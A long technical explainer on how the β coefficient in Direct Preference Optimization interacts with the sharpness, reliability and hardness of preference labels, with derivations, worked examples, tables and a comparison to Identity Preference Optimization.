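# The KL penalty in Direct Preference Optimization and the strength of preference labels

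## What does β do in DPO, and what makes a preference label sharp?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about pairs of responses. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the one a rater preferred. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and a coefficient, β, limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the same kind of pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it.

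Most DPO runs use one β for the whole dataset, typically 0.1. But labels within a dataset vary in strength. One may reflect a unanimous verdict on a dangerous error, and another a single rater's mild preference for shorter answers. Researchers disagree about whether β should depend on this difference and, if so, in which direction.

### The objective and its solution

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF already used. The model in training, or policy, is π, and it should earn a high reward r(x, y) for its response y to a prompt x. Against that stands a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

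maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy itself generates. It is measured in nats and is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing it: a learned reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

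The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose response A earns one unit of reward more than response B. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of A over B by e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference if the rewards stay fixed, because the formula divides the rewards by β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes β as a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on the policy's distance from the reference. That distance depends on the rewards as well as on β.

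### From rewards to the DPO loss

Raters report choices, not rewards. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

p = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The reward gap equals the log-odds of p, log(p/(1−p)). It is zero for an even split, 0.85 for a 70% preference, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%, and it would have to be infinite for certainty.

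Rafailov and colleagues then turned the exact solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and share the same Z(x), so the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, what remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

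loss = −log σ(βh)

h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The log-ratio gap h measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The product βh is the implicit reward margin.

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and response B claims that the sky reflects the sea. The reference policy gives A a log-probability of −20 and B −19, so it slightly favours the wrong answer. A rater picks A. After some training, the policy gives A −18.5 and B −22.5. A has gained 1.5 and B has lost 3.5, so h = 5. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that a rater prefers A. At β = 0.5, the same policy has a margin of 2.5 and an implied preference of 92%. To express 92% at β = 0.1, h would have to reach 25, so a smaller β both permits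 and requires a larger move from the reference policy.

A larger β makes training steps larger at first but smaller once h is large. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−βh). At the start of training, h is zero and the weight is β/2, which is 0.25 for β = 0.5 and 0.05 for β = 0.1. At h = 5, both weights are about 0.038. At h = 10, the weight for β = 0.5 is only an eighth of the weight for β = 0.1.

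This probably explains why papers describe β in conflicting ways. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls low values aggressive and high values conservative, while *SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". The *SP^2DPO* description fits the first steps of a run, but the derivation supports the *β-DPO* description for where the policy settles.

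### Hard labels, soft labels and sharpness

A hard label records only which response won. The standard DPO loss uses the direction of a preference but not its strength, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) observe in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. A soft label records an estimate of the preference probability p, such as a 70% probability that response A beats response B. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes getting this estimate by polling several raters or by taking scores from an AI judge.

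One simple way to train on a soft label is to average the loss over the two possible outcomes, giving the recorded order a weight of 0.7 and the reverse order 0.3. That averaged loss is lowest where βh equals the log-odds of 70%, which at β = 0.1 means h ≈ 8.5. Under a hard label, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as h grows.

A preference is sharper the further its probability is from 50% on the log-odds scale. Sharpening by a factor k multiplies the log-odds by k, so k = 2 turns a 70% preference into 84% and a 90% preference into nearly 99%. Hard labels are the extreme case, because they give every winner a probability of 100%.

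Sharpness still combines the reward gap with rater noise. Khorasani and colleagues model raters as perceiving the true reward plus some noise, and the amount of noise varies from prompt to prompt. The preference probability then depends on the reward gap divided by the noise. A gap of 2.2 with one unit of noise and a gap of 4.4 with two units both yield a 90% preference, so we can't distinguish them by collecting more votes on that pair.

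### Four things called "strong" preference data

"Strong" can mean that the two responses differ greatly in value, that raters agree on the winner, that the label is trustworthy, or that the pair is easy to tell apart. In practice, these tend to increase together. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers who compared user-interface designs picked the same winner only 62% of the time, but they agreed more often on the types of screen for which they gave more emphatic verdicts (a correlation of 0.77 across 20 types).

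Khorasani and colleagues found something similar in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They set aside one annotator's vote and checked whether firm judgements from the others predicted it. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96% of the time when they mildly favoured one response, and in all 3,929 votes when their preference was firmer. These rates overstate agreement because the audit kept only cases in which all the other annotators agreed. Firmer judgements do correlate with agreement, but the correlation is a poor guide to any single pair.

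Value and agreement are the easiest to separate. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two improvements, one that removes an obvious spelling error and one that replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both the same reward gap, although the medical correction matters far more. To measure value directly, they collected over 25,000 judgements of how much labellers would pay to swap the worse response for the better one. Replacing a stray spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures scored 6.34 on their scale, which is high, while choosing the more formal of two accurate explanations of the nuclear family scored only 0.13. Stated willingness to pay is a limited measure because no money changed hands, but it does give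 some information about the size of an improvement that a vote leaves out.

The opposite case, in which raters feel strongly about a pair but disagree on the winner, is also common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets. Leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed on the winner in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. For example, one prompt asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically; one response rejected the premise and the other offered suggestions. A majority vote turns such a split into an ordinary hard label. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels, the models predicted similar reward gaps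 for these pairs and for pairs on which raters agreed.

Confidence in a label is a separate property that depends on how much evidence supports the estimate, not on the estimate's value. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats p as the share of a population that prefers a response and estimates it from m votes, with a variance of p(1−p)/m. Suppose 1,000 raters split 550 to 450. Agreement is weak, but the estimate of 55% has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points. Now suppose three raters all choose A. They agree perfectly, but if the true preference for A were 70%, all three would still choose A about a third of the time. Most preference datasets hold a single comparison per pair, so a hard label shows perfect apparent agreement but rests on very little evidence.

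A method can lose this distinction even when its data record it. He and colleagues ask language models to rate the size of the gap between two responses and, separately, their confidence that the gap is real and the recorded order is justified. They then multiply the two ratings and convert the product into a β for that pair. A large but doubtful gap can therefore get the same β as a small but more certain one. For example, a gap of 0.9 with confidence 0.3 and a gap of 0.3 with confidence 0.9 both give 0.27, and so a β of about 0.10.

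The remaining pairs are those whose answers are easy to tell apart, which doesn't make them easy to rank. Zhang and colleagues list a pair of answers on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One is 356 words long and the other 53, yet raters disagreed about which was better. Conversely, two long answers about a drug dose might differ only in the position of a decimal point, which is hard to spot and could be fatal. Wu and colleagues built their "high gap" data for *β-DPO* by keeping the preferred responses from a dialogue dataset and replacing the rejected ones with the output of a small 2.8-billion-parameter model. They regard the resulting pairs as lower in quality than the originals because a model learns less from an easy contrast, so a pair that is "strong" in this sense is close to weak evidence.

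### Flipped labels and poor responses

"Noisy", like "strong", can mean more than one thing. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, distinguish pairwise noise, where the label ranks the worse response above the better, from pointwise noise, where the text itself is bad. With film reviews, pairwise noise would be a poor review labelled as better than a good one, and pointwise noise would be a review full of meaningless chatter. Their experiments on pointwise noise put the bad text into the fine-tuning stage before DPO, so they test the effect of a damaged reference policy more than the effect of bad pairs.

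The DPO loss depends on the difference between two responses, so a flipped label reverses the sign of the margin, as the notation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows. Training on that label then pushes the policy to favor the worse response. A correctly ordered pair still pushes the policy in the right direction, even if both responses are poor.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with pairs written entirely by weaker models. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average benchmark score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5, while ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone cut it sharply, to 56.1. In a second test, they paired the model's own answers with those of a smaller model from the same family. Training the model to prefer its own answers raised the average slightly, to 64.3,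 and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

Another experiment by Geng and colleagues is more relevant to β. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. After they trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it wrote 81 per answer. The labels were correct, but they only favored more headings and set no limit on the number.

### Two rival intuitions about β

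One intuition is that stronger evidence justifies a weaker KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, because the rewards can't be trusted far from it. If many careful raters agree on the labels, this risk is smaller and the policy can move further, which means a smaller β. Statisticians similarly give a prior belief less weight as data accumulate.

The opposing view is that strong labels call for a larger β, and so a tighter KL penalty. A sharp preference implies a large reward gap, which already moves the optimal policy further at any fixed β. Lowering β as well would count the same strength twice, and with hard labels the loss keeps pushing the gap wider without limit. *β-DPO* (Wu et al.) follows this rule, raising β when the responses are easy to tell apart and lowering it when they are close. He et al. also give their strongest pairs the largest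 β, but they do it to increase those pairs' influence on training.

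## How much further does the policy move when labels are sharpened?

The two intuitions about β disagree partly over how far a sharper label already moves the policy. Under idealized conditions, algebra answers that exactly. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, the training labels reflect that share, and the policy can reach any log-ratio gap h. The DPO loss, averaged over the two outcomes as for a soft label, has a slope of β(σ(βh) − p), so it is lowest at

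h = log-odds(p)/β

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the logistic loss has no other minimum when p lies strictly between 0 and 1. With labels sharpened by a factor k, the optimum becomes

h = (k/β) · log-odds(p)

The optimal policy's odds of A over B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by (p/(1−p))^(k/β), so the optimum depends on k and β only through their ratio. Doubling the sharpness k of every label has the same effect as halving β, and doubling both k and β has no effect.

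Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, derived the same rule for a whole distribution of responses and tested it on a toy problem in which the responses were numbers between −10 and 10. A simulated rater favoured numbers around −2.5 and 2.5, and the reference model was a broad bell curve centred on zero. When they ran DPO with β set to 1, 4 and 16, the trained model matched the prediction each time. The prediction was the reference distribution multiplied by the rater's distribution raised to the power 1/β. The test used a small network with plentiful data, which is very different from a language model, so it mainly confirms that the algebra is right.

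### A two-response example

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. At β = 1, the optimal policy then chooses A as often as raters do. A 70% preference for A moves the policy 0.08 nats from the reference, a 90% preference 0.37 nats and a 99% preference 0.64 nats. The most it can move is log 2, or 0.69 nats, when it always chooses A.

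The table starts from a 70% preference and varies k and β.

| Sharpness k | β | Policy's probability of A | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 97% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.69 |

Sharper labels move the policy further even when β stays the same. Labels that are twice as sharp double the gap, and someone who halves β in response doubles it again, to four times the original. If labels become k times as sharp, multiplying β by k restores the old policy.

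Sharpening labels by a factor of k increases the KL divergence by more than a factor of k for close calls and by less for strong preferences. For a small gap h, the divergence is roughly h²/8, so doubling the sharpness nearly quadruples it. For a 90% preference at β = 1, doubling the sharpness moves the policy from 90% to 98.8% but raises the divergence only from 0.37 to 0.63 nats, because the policy already puts most of its probability on the preferred response. At β = 0.1, the usual setting, even a modest majority can leave little room for sharpening to move the policy further. Before any sharpening, the optimal policy already turns a 51% majority into 60% and a 60% majority into 98%.

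These distances hold only when there are two responses. With more, the identity still gives the gap between responses that raters compared, but it may not determine the rest of the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give an example with three responses, only two of which appear in the data. Their example uses a different loss built on the same gap h, but the point also applies to DPO. With a uniform reference, a 70% preference for A over B and β = 1, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 47%, 20% and 33% has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 7%, 3% and 90%. The first is 0.05 nats from the reference and the second 0.71. Wills and colleagues add that both responses in a pair can lose probability even while their ratio moves in the intended direction.

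### Did the values change, or only the labels?

Whether to multiply β by k depends on why the labels became sharper. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) makes this easier to see by splitting β in two. One part is λ, the KL coefficient in the original reward objective. The other is s, the scale of the raters' noise, so that raters choose A with probability σ((r_A − r_B)/s). The coefficient that belongs in the DPO loss is then

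β = λ/s

If raters become twice as decisive while the rewards stay the same, the noise s halves and the log-odds double. β must then double to keep the original trade-off between reward and KL, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If instead the reward gaps double and the noise stays the same, β should stay the same too. The policy then moves further, as it should under the reward objective when a response is worth more.

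It is impossible to tell from preference probabilities alone which of these has happened, but it is often possible to tell from the history of the dataset. If a team relabels the same pairs by a new procedure and the preferences come out sharper, the responses are no better or worse than before, so the extra sharpness comes from the procedure and β should rise. If the same raters follow the same instructions on new pairs and their preferences are sharper, the responses within each new pair probably differ more in value, and β can stay where it is.

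Majority voting is a common source of artificial sharpness. If 70% of raters prefer A, the majority of a random panel of three will choose A 78% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five will do so 84% of the time. On the log-odds scale, a panel of five is equivalent to k ≈ 1.9 for a 70% preference and 2.2 for a 90% preference. A team that replaces single votes with five-person majorities could therefore raise β from 0.1 to about 0.2 and get roughly the same policy. The change would still help, because fewer labels would contradict the majority view.

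Sampling an AI judge's verdicts at a low temperature can sharpen labels in much the same way. A temperature of T divides the judge's log-odds by T, so a temperature of 0.5 means k = 2. If the judge's probabilities were accurate at a temperature of 1, β should double to compensate. At a temperature of zero, the judge always gives the more probable verdict, however small the margin, and no finite β can compensate for that. Rounding a soft label to 0 or 1 has the same effect.

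*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar use for β in ordinary RLHF. A reward model that overfits its comparisons exaggerates reward gaps. The optimal policy depends on the reward only after it is divided by β, so a suitable β can scale the gaps back closer to the true preferences.

An experiment in *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) fits this account. A language model judged its own answers and was then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. A judge that can hardly tell two answers apart has a preference near 50%, but it still has to pick a winner, and the label records that choice as certain. The trained model solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt with β = 0.1 and 13.56% with β = 5, the best of the five values tested. The paper gives noisy self-judged pairs as the likely reason for needing such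 a strong penalty. Even the best DPO run did worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a larger β limited the harm from these labels but did not make them useful. The best run also used a different learning rate and number of epochs, which may account for part of the gain.

Raising β by a factor of k restores the optimum but not the training path. For the earlier 70% preference at β = 1, doubling both the sharpness and β makes the first gradient on the pair about 3.4 times as large, so a run that stops early could still end up further from the reference. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* considers a version of the loss divided by β. Dividing by β reduces the factor in this example to 1.7.

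### What a Bayesian reading adds

The argument for using a smaller β when labels get sharper, which has so far looked like a mistake, rests on trust in the reward. Its best-known formal basis is a Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the optimal policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Multiplying the two and normalizing gives the policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for any β over the full run of a multi-step agent.

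For example, suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 25% and B 75%, and the reward gap is 2.2, equivalent to evidence of 9 to 1 in favour of A. At β = 1, the odds go from 1:3 to 3:1, and the policy chooses A 75% of the time. At β = 2, the evidence is weighted as only 3 to 1, which gives an even split. At β = 0.5, it is weighted as 81 to 1, and A's probability rises to 96%. Bayes' rule would give the same result if two independent sources each supplied the 9-to-1 evidence. On this reading, setting β = 0.1 is equivalent to assuming that ten independent sources supplied each preference.

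*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a modest update under a strong penalty and, at the other extreme, a model that treats the observation as "absolute truth". This loosely supports using a smaller β when the reward is more trustworthy. But Korbak and colleagues say the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, and their equivalence holds for every β, so it doesn't determine which value to use.

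Trust in the labels can also change separately from their sharpness. Adding 9,000 votes to the earlier 550-to-450 split, in the same proportion, makes the 55% estimate much more certain but leaves the log-odds at 0.2, so under the identity, the policy moves no further. Lowering β to reflect the added certainty therefore wouldn't count the new votes twice.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much lower β should be when each pair has more votes. The reward objective is linear in r, so when the reward is uncertain, only its expected value matters. Suppose true log-odds vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 around zero. For a close call, an estimate from m votes has a variance of about 4/m, and the best guess at the true log-odds is the estimate multiplied by m/(m+4). That factor is 0.75 with 12 votes and 0.9 with 36. Since shrinking the log-odds is equivalent to raising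 β, going from 12 votes to 36 justifies lowering β by about a sixth. As the number of votes grows without limit, the factor approaches 1 and β stops falling. In this model, more votes remove only the part of the penalty that compensates for noisy labels, so they never justify dropping the penalty entirely.

The calculation covers only the error from having too few votes. Collecting more votes on the same pairs does little to correct rewards that are wrong on unfamiliar text. The choice of β may also matter less in practice than in the formulas. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that in RLHF, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run once it reaches a chosen KL.

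More decisive raters complicate the choice of β because they can change both k and the appropriate λ. Suppose expert raters replace novices on the same pairs, and preferences of 70% become 84%. If the experts are applying the same standards with fewer slips, k has gone from 1 to 2, and β should double to keep the same λ. But λ could be somewhat lower under the Bayesian argument, because the experts' verdicts are more reliable. If λ falls by a sixth, β should be about 1.7 times its old value. The original β would be right again only if λ fell by half, which is possible in principle.

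### When the policy copies the raters and when it exaggerates them

Another way to judge a choice of β is to ask whether the policy gives each response a probability equal to its share of support among raters. Xiao and colleagues show that the optimal policy does this if β = 1 and the reference policy gives all valid responses equal probability. If either condition doesn't hold, the optimal policy generally fails to match those shares.

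Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion and 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea. With an even reference policy and β = 1, the policy suggests coffee 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, it suggests coffee more than 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. It occurs here even though the reward captures the raters' preferences exactly, so better labels alone won't prevent it.

The reference policy can cause a similar problem in the opposite direction. If it suggests tea 90% of the time, then at β = 1 the trained policy suggests coffee only 21% of the time. A β of about 0.28 would restore coffee's 70% share, but the right value would be different for every prompt. If the reference policy never suggests coffee, no finite reward at any β can make the trained policy do so.

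Reference policies usually give one response in a pair much more probability than the other. When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more spread out. They suspect this is partly due to response length, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. They also argue that early stopping can reduce the bias but can't remove it, because the target itself is biased.

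The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards diverse output, which in theory makes the policy match rater proportions exactly. On OPT-1.3B, the plain version produced gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely text is, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. A second version kept the reference model as a check on implausible text. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These 2024 experiments show that the bias can shrink, but they used small models trained with RLHF, so they provide little evidence about DPO on current systems.

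Matching the split among raters isn't always desirable. If 30% of raters think the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, a policy that gives their answer 30% of the time is worse than one that never does. Xiao and colleagues have in mind questions where the split itself matters. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always picks the favourite doesn't show this. So a small β does more harm where raters differ in taste than where some of them are mistaken, but hard labels don't distinguish the two cases.

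Whether β must equal 1 also depends on what raters are judging. Dumoulin and colleagues note that raters might judge only how much a response improves on the reference model's normal output, as DPO's formula assumes. In that case, DPO recovers their ideal distribution exactly, without requiring β = 1 or a uniform reference model. It may not be possible to tell from the data alone which assumption is right, because both can produce the same choices.

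### When no reward fits the preferences

All of this assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score and treats the gap between two scores as the log-odds that raters prefer one response to the other. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, each gap is about 0.85. The gap between A and C is then about 1.7, so under the model 84% of raters must prefer A to C.

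Suppose only 60% of raters prefer A to C. A still beats B and C, and B still beats C, so there is no cycle, but no set of scores can produce these three percentages. If each pair is equally common in the data, the DPO loss is lowest when the implied preferences are 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. Each is off by about ten percentage points, and two fairly clear preferences now look close.

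Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure with triangle-curl. For any three responses, they add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The sum is always zero under Bradley-Terry, but it is 1.3 in the example. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when some set of scores explains the preferences. When it is above zero and preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the DPO loss has a floor above the best possible value. A larger network can't lower that floor, because the limitation is in the form of the loss. This theorem about the loss doesn't by itself establish how much worse the model's answers become.

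Switching from DPO to RLHF doesn't help. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward. This holds even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as a best fit with finite rewards exists.

The k/β identity can fail badly in these cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built an example with four responses. A beats B 99% of the time. B beats C, C beats A, and D beats each of the others, all 75% of the time. They report that DPO picks A at β = 0.1 and attribute this to A's near-certain win over B. But when every pair is equally common, the exact minimum of the DPO loss ranks responses by average win rate, which puts D first. Their result therefore probably depends on how they sampled the pairs or trained the policy.

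For the same four responses at β = 1, the exact optimum has a gap of 0.52 between A and B. Doubling the sharpness of every preference reduces this gap to 0.24, when it should double it. A's win rate over B can hardly rise from 99%, while its win rates against C and D drop from 25% to 10%, which lowers its overall score. Doubling β to compensate would halve the gap again, to 0.12, and take the policy further from the optimum before sharpening.

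Pooling raters with different tastes can produce preferences that no single score explains. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people rating cups of coffee, one of whom likes it iced and the other hot. The dataset doesn't record who gave which rating. Each rater has strong preferences, but the pooled preferences are close to 50% over large ranges of temperature. A model trained on them learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes. Changing β doesn't help, because it scales every gap by the same factor and leaves the fitted scores in the same order.

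They found the same effect in text. When they simulated one rater who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, the trained model wrote many medium-length sentences. In the coffee example, they separated the raters' preferences without knowing who had rated what, but the same approach didn't work on the sentences.

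## Why does β fail to hold the policy back when labels are all-or-nothing?

The rule h = log-odds(p)/β gives a finite value only if some raters disagree. If everyone prefers A to B, then p = 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so h is infinite however large β is. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whether β is 0.1 or 1,000. The KL penalty therefore weakens as preferences approach certainty and has no effect when p = 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based their case against DPO on this point.

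In the original reward objective, each nat of KL divergence lowers the objective by β. In the DPO loss, β only multiplies h inside the logistic function, where h is the policy's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses minus the reference model's. With a soft label of 70%, the other 30% adds a term that rises with h, so the loss is lowest at a finite h, which depends on β. A hard label removes that term, so the loss keeps falling as h grows, whatever positive value β has.

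RLHF has the same flaw in principle, because a Bradley-Terry reward model would also need infinite reward gaps to fit unanimous labels perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because reward models underfit such labels, partly because developers regularize them. If the reward model stops at a gap of 3, the second stage balances a finite reward against the KL penalty, and the optimal h is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives the same explanation.

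### One vote looks like unanimity

Raters may rarely be truly unanimous, but small samples often make them look unanimous. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, a dataset with only one vote on this pair will record a 100% preference, with a four in five chance that it is for A and a one in five chance that it is for B. The optimal DPO policy for that dataset always gives the recorded winner.

Collecting more votes per pair only slowly reduces the chance that they are unanimous. If 80% of raters prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, five a third of the time and ten 11% of the time. If 99% prefer A, even 100 votes have a 37% chance of being unanimous. Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair.

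### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a bandit problem, in which the policy chose among three responses, A, B and C, with no prompt and no neural network. The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers that a softmax function turned into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons. They tested several values of β, with ten random seeds for each. They compared DPO with their own alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), whose loss has a finite target for h.

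The first dataset had one comparison for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. DPO converged on always choosing A at every β tested. Under IPO, a large β kept the policy spread over all three responses. For a uniform reference policy, the exact IPO solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1.

Three comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention this case but don't pursue it. The DPO loss for a cycle is lowest when all three gaps are zero, so the optimal policy equals the reference policy at every β. The labels are still all-or-nothing, but no ranking satisfies all of them, and this contradiction keeps the gaps finite.

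In another experiment, one response, C, never wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove C's probability to zero at every β, while IPO lowered it gradually as the penalty weakened. The dataset printed in the paper contains only one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Neither loss would change C's probability on those data, so the printed dataset is probably a misprint. The reported result follows if C has lost even once. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once and B has beaten C once. The DPO optimum then gives C zero probability at every β, while the IPO optimum gives it 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1.

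They expect this second failure to be much more common in real data than the first. The dataset is small compared with the enormous number of possible responses, so many responses appear only once, and half of all appearances are losses. A single loss is weak evidence, and they argue that the policy should stay close to the reference policy in such cases for safety.

### From log-odds to probabilities

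On the log-odds scale, a rise from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 91%. IPO measures preferences by the probability itself, on which the first rise is worth 0.9 percentage points and the second 41. The objective becomes

maximise  E[p(y ≻ μ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ is the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset, and p(y ≻ μ) is the average chance that a rater prefers y to a response drawn from μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the ordinary RLHF objective with this kind of win rate as the reward. The exact solution has the same form as before, so the gap between two responses y and y′ is

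h = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] / β

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so h can never exceed 1/β. But DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains.

Training on this formula directly would require the win rates, and a dataset holds only individual votes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a squared error on single votes has the same minimum as a squared error on win rates, provided that both responses in each pair come independently from μ. Each vote then enters the loss twice. With the winner listed first, the target for h is 1/β; with the loser listed first, the target is zero. Adding the two squared errors and dropping constants leaves a target halfway between them:

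loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5 nats for every hard-labelled pair. In the earlier blue-sky example, training had brought the policy to h = 5, where IPO would stop but DPO would keep widening the gap. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the IPO optimum gives the winner a probability of 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. β therefore controls the policy again, although the customary 0.1 is still a light penalty.

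When pairs share responses, the policy can't always meet every target. In the dataset where A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, the target gap is 5 for every pair, but gaps of 5 between A and B and between B and C would make the gap between A and C 10. The IPO loss is lowest when the gaps are 3.3 between A and B, 3.3 between B and C, and 6.7 between A and C.

The two scales can also rank responses differently. For the earlier four-response example, the table shows each response's average against all four responses, counting the match with itself as even, and the exact optima for a uniform reference policy at β = 0.1.

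| Response | Wins against A, B, C, D | Average win rate | Average log-odds | IPO optimum | DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | –, 99%, 25%, 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 12% | 0.02% |
| B | 1%, –, 75%, 25% | 38% | −1.15 | 4% | under 0.01% |
| C | 75%, 25%, –, 25% | 44% | −0.27 | 6% | under 0.01% |
| D | 75%, 75%, 75%, – | 69% | 0.82 | 78% | 99.98% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that IPO chose D in the experiment where DPO chose A. The log-odds column shows how one 99% preference could cause the difference, although the DPO loss doesn't simply average log-odds here. On average log-odds, A's one lopsided win nearly makes up for two clear defeats, and A would overtake D if its win rate over B rose from 99% to 99.6%. On the probability scale, A would remain far behind even with a perfect record against B. The exact optimum of the DPO loss favours D, as IPO's does, but the two optima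 differ more clearly in concentration. At the same β, DPO leaves almost no probability for the other three responses, while IPO leaves them 22%.

### What IPO gives up

IPO can still reflect the strength of a preference if the dataset contains many votes on the same pair. Votes for A have a target of 1/(2β) and votes for B have a target of −1/(2β), so the average squared error is lowest at the weighted average of the targets, (p − 0.5)/β, where p is the share of votes for A. The next table compares this with the DPO optimum at β = 0.1.

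| Raters who prefer A | DPO optimum for h (nats) | IPO optimum for h (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
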